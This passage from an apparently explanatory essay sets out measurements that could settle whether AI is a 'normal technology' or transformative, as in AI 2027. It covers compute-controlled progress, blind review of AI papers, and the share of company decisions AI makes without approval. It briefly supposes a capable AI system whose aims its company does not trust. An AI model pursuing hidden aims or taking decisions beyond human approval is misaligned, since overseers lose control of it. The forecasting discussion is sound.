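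Suppose, for illustration, that N gives this a 2% chance. Someone who initially gave T a 25% chance should raise that to about 90% if such AI arrives in time. If it doesn't, they should lower it to between 11% and 18%, depending on which end of the project's range they use. A 2027 without such AI would therefore weaken the transformative view without refuting it. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the test won't count if companies or governments slow development, as the forecasters urge them to.

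### Observations that still separate the views

Several measurements could show which view is more accurate before anyone builds strong AGI. Neither side has published the values it expects for most of them, so the predictions below are inferred from each side's arguments.

| Measurement | Expected if N is right | Expected if T is right |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to users for each unit of code written | Keeps falling as code multiplies | Recovers as AI takes over testing, review and release |
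| An AI company's yearly progress with computing power held fixed | Speeds up for a while, then levels off | Speeds up more each year |
| Expert reviewers' acceptance of AI papers on open-ended questions | Stays far below the rate for human papers for many years | Approaches the human rate within a few years |
| Delay between a proven capability and its unsupervised use in a regulated field | Remains many years | Shortens with each new capability |
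| Share of major decisions at AI companies that AI makes without approval | Stays small | Rises quickly |
| Practice on a real job that AI needs after training on games and simulations | Stays large, and separate for each job | Falls towards what a new employee needs |

Demirer and colleagues' data already provide a baseline for the software measurement. Releases rose far less than coding activity, and total use of new products didn't rise at all. Hours of use are a poor measure of benefit over the long run, because people have limited time to spend on software however good it gets. Researchers could instead record what customers pay for new products, or how much faster they finish the work they bought the software for. They should also include software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't appear in app stores.

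To measure progress at fixed computing power, a company could give its researchers the same computing budget every year, for both experiments and training, and record how much better the resulting model is. This would separate the effect of better ideas from that of more computing power more cleanly than METR could. Only the companies can run such a test, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results secret. In the joint statement, both camps agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and that information about capabilities should get out of the companies quickly.

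The reviewers in the CRUX study knew that AI had written the papers they rejected. A stronger version would mix AI papers with human ones, hide who wrote which and use many more of both. Automatically scored tests can't replace such a study, because AI could improve greatly on work that is easy to check while reviewers kept rejecting its papers. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the software tasks AI can handle are about 20 times as long when they are easy to check as they are in METR's usual set. Its author had expected a factor of about 4.

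To measure the delay in a regulated field, researchers need to decide in advance when it starts and ends. In medicine, it might start when AI matches doctors at a task in a realistic trial, rather than in an exam, and end when AI handles a tenth of such cases with no human sign-off. A short delay would be strong evidence against the normal-technology view. A long delay would be much weaker evidence against the transformative view, because AI 2027 predicts that AI companies, governments and armies will matter far more than hospitals.

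How much authority AI companies give their AI systems is probably the fairest test, because both sides have committed themselves on it. Narayanan did so in his exchange with Cotra, and AI 2027 did so by predicting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The baseline is the 0% at the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart. A rapid rise would favour the transformative view. If the share stayed low, researchers would have to find out why, since a company might withhold authority from a capable system whose aims it didn't trust.

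The amount of practice AI needs is the hardest of these to measure, because outsiders rarely know what a model has already seen in training. Cotra's example is a model that has played ten million rounds of different video games and then needs only 10,000 examples of real work, rather than ten million, to become a lawyer. Narayanan suggests giving a model a phrasebook for a language that was absent from its training data. Researchers had already tried something similar, but Cotra finds that test unsatisfying because the model never had to become fluent. Narayanan agrees that the standard should be human-level fluency.
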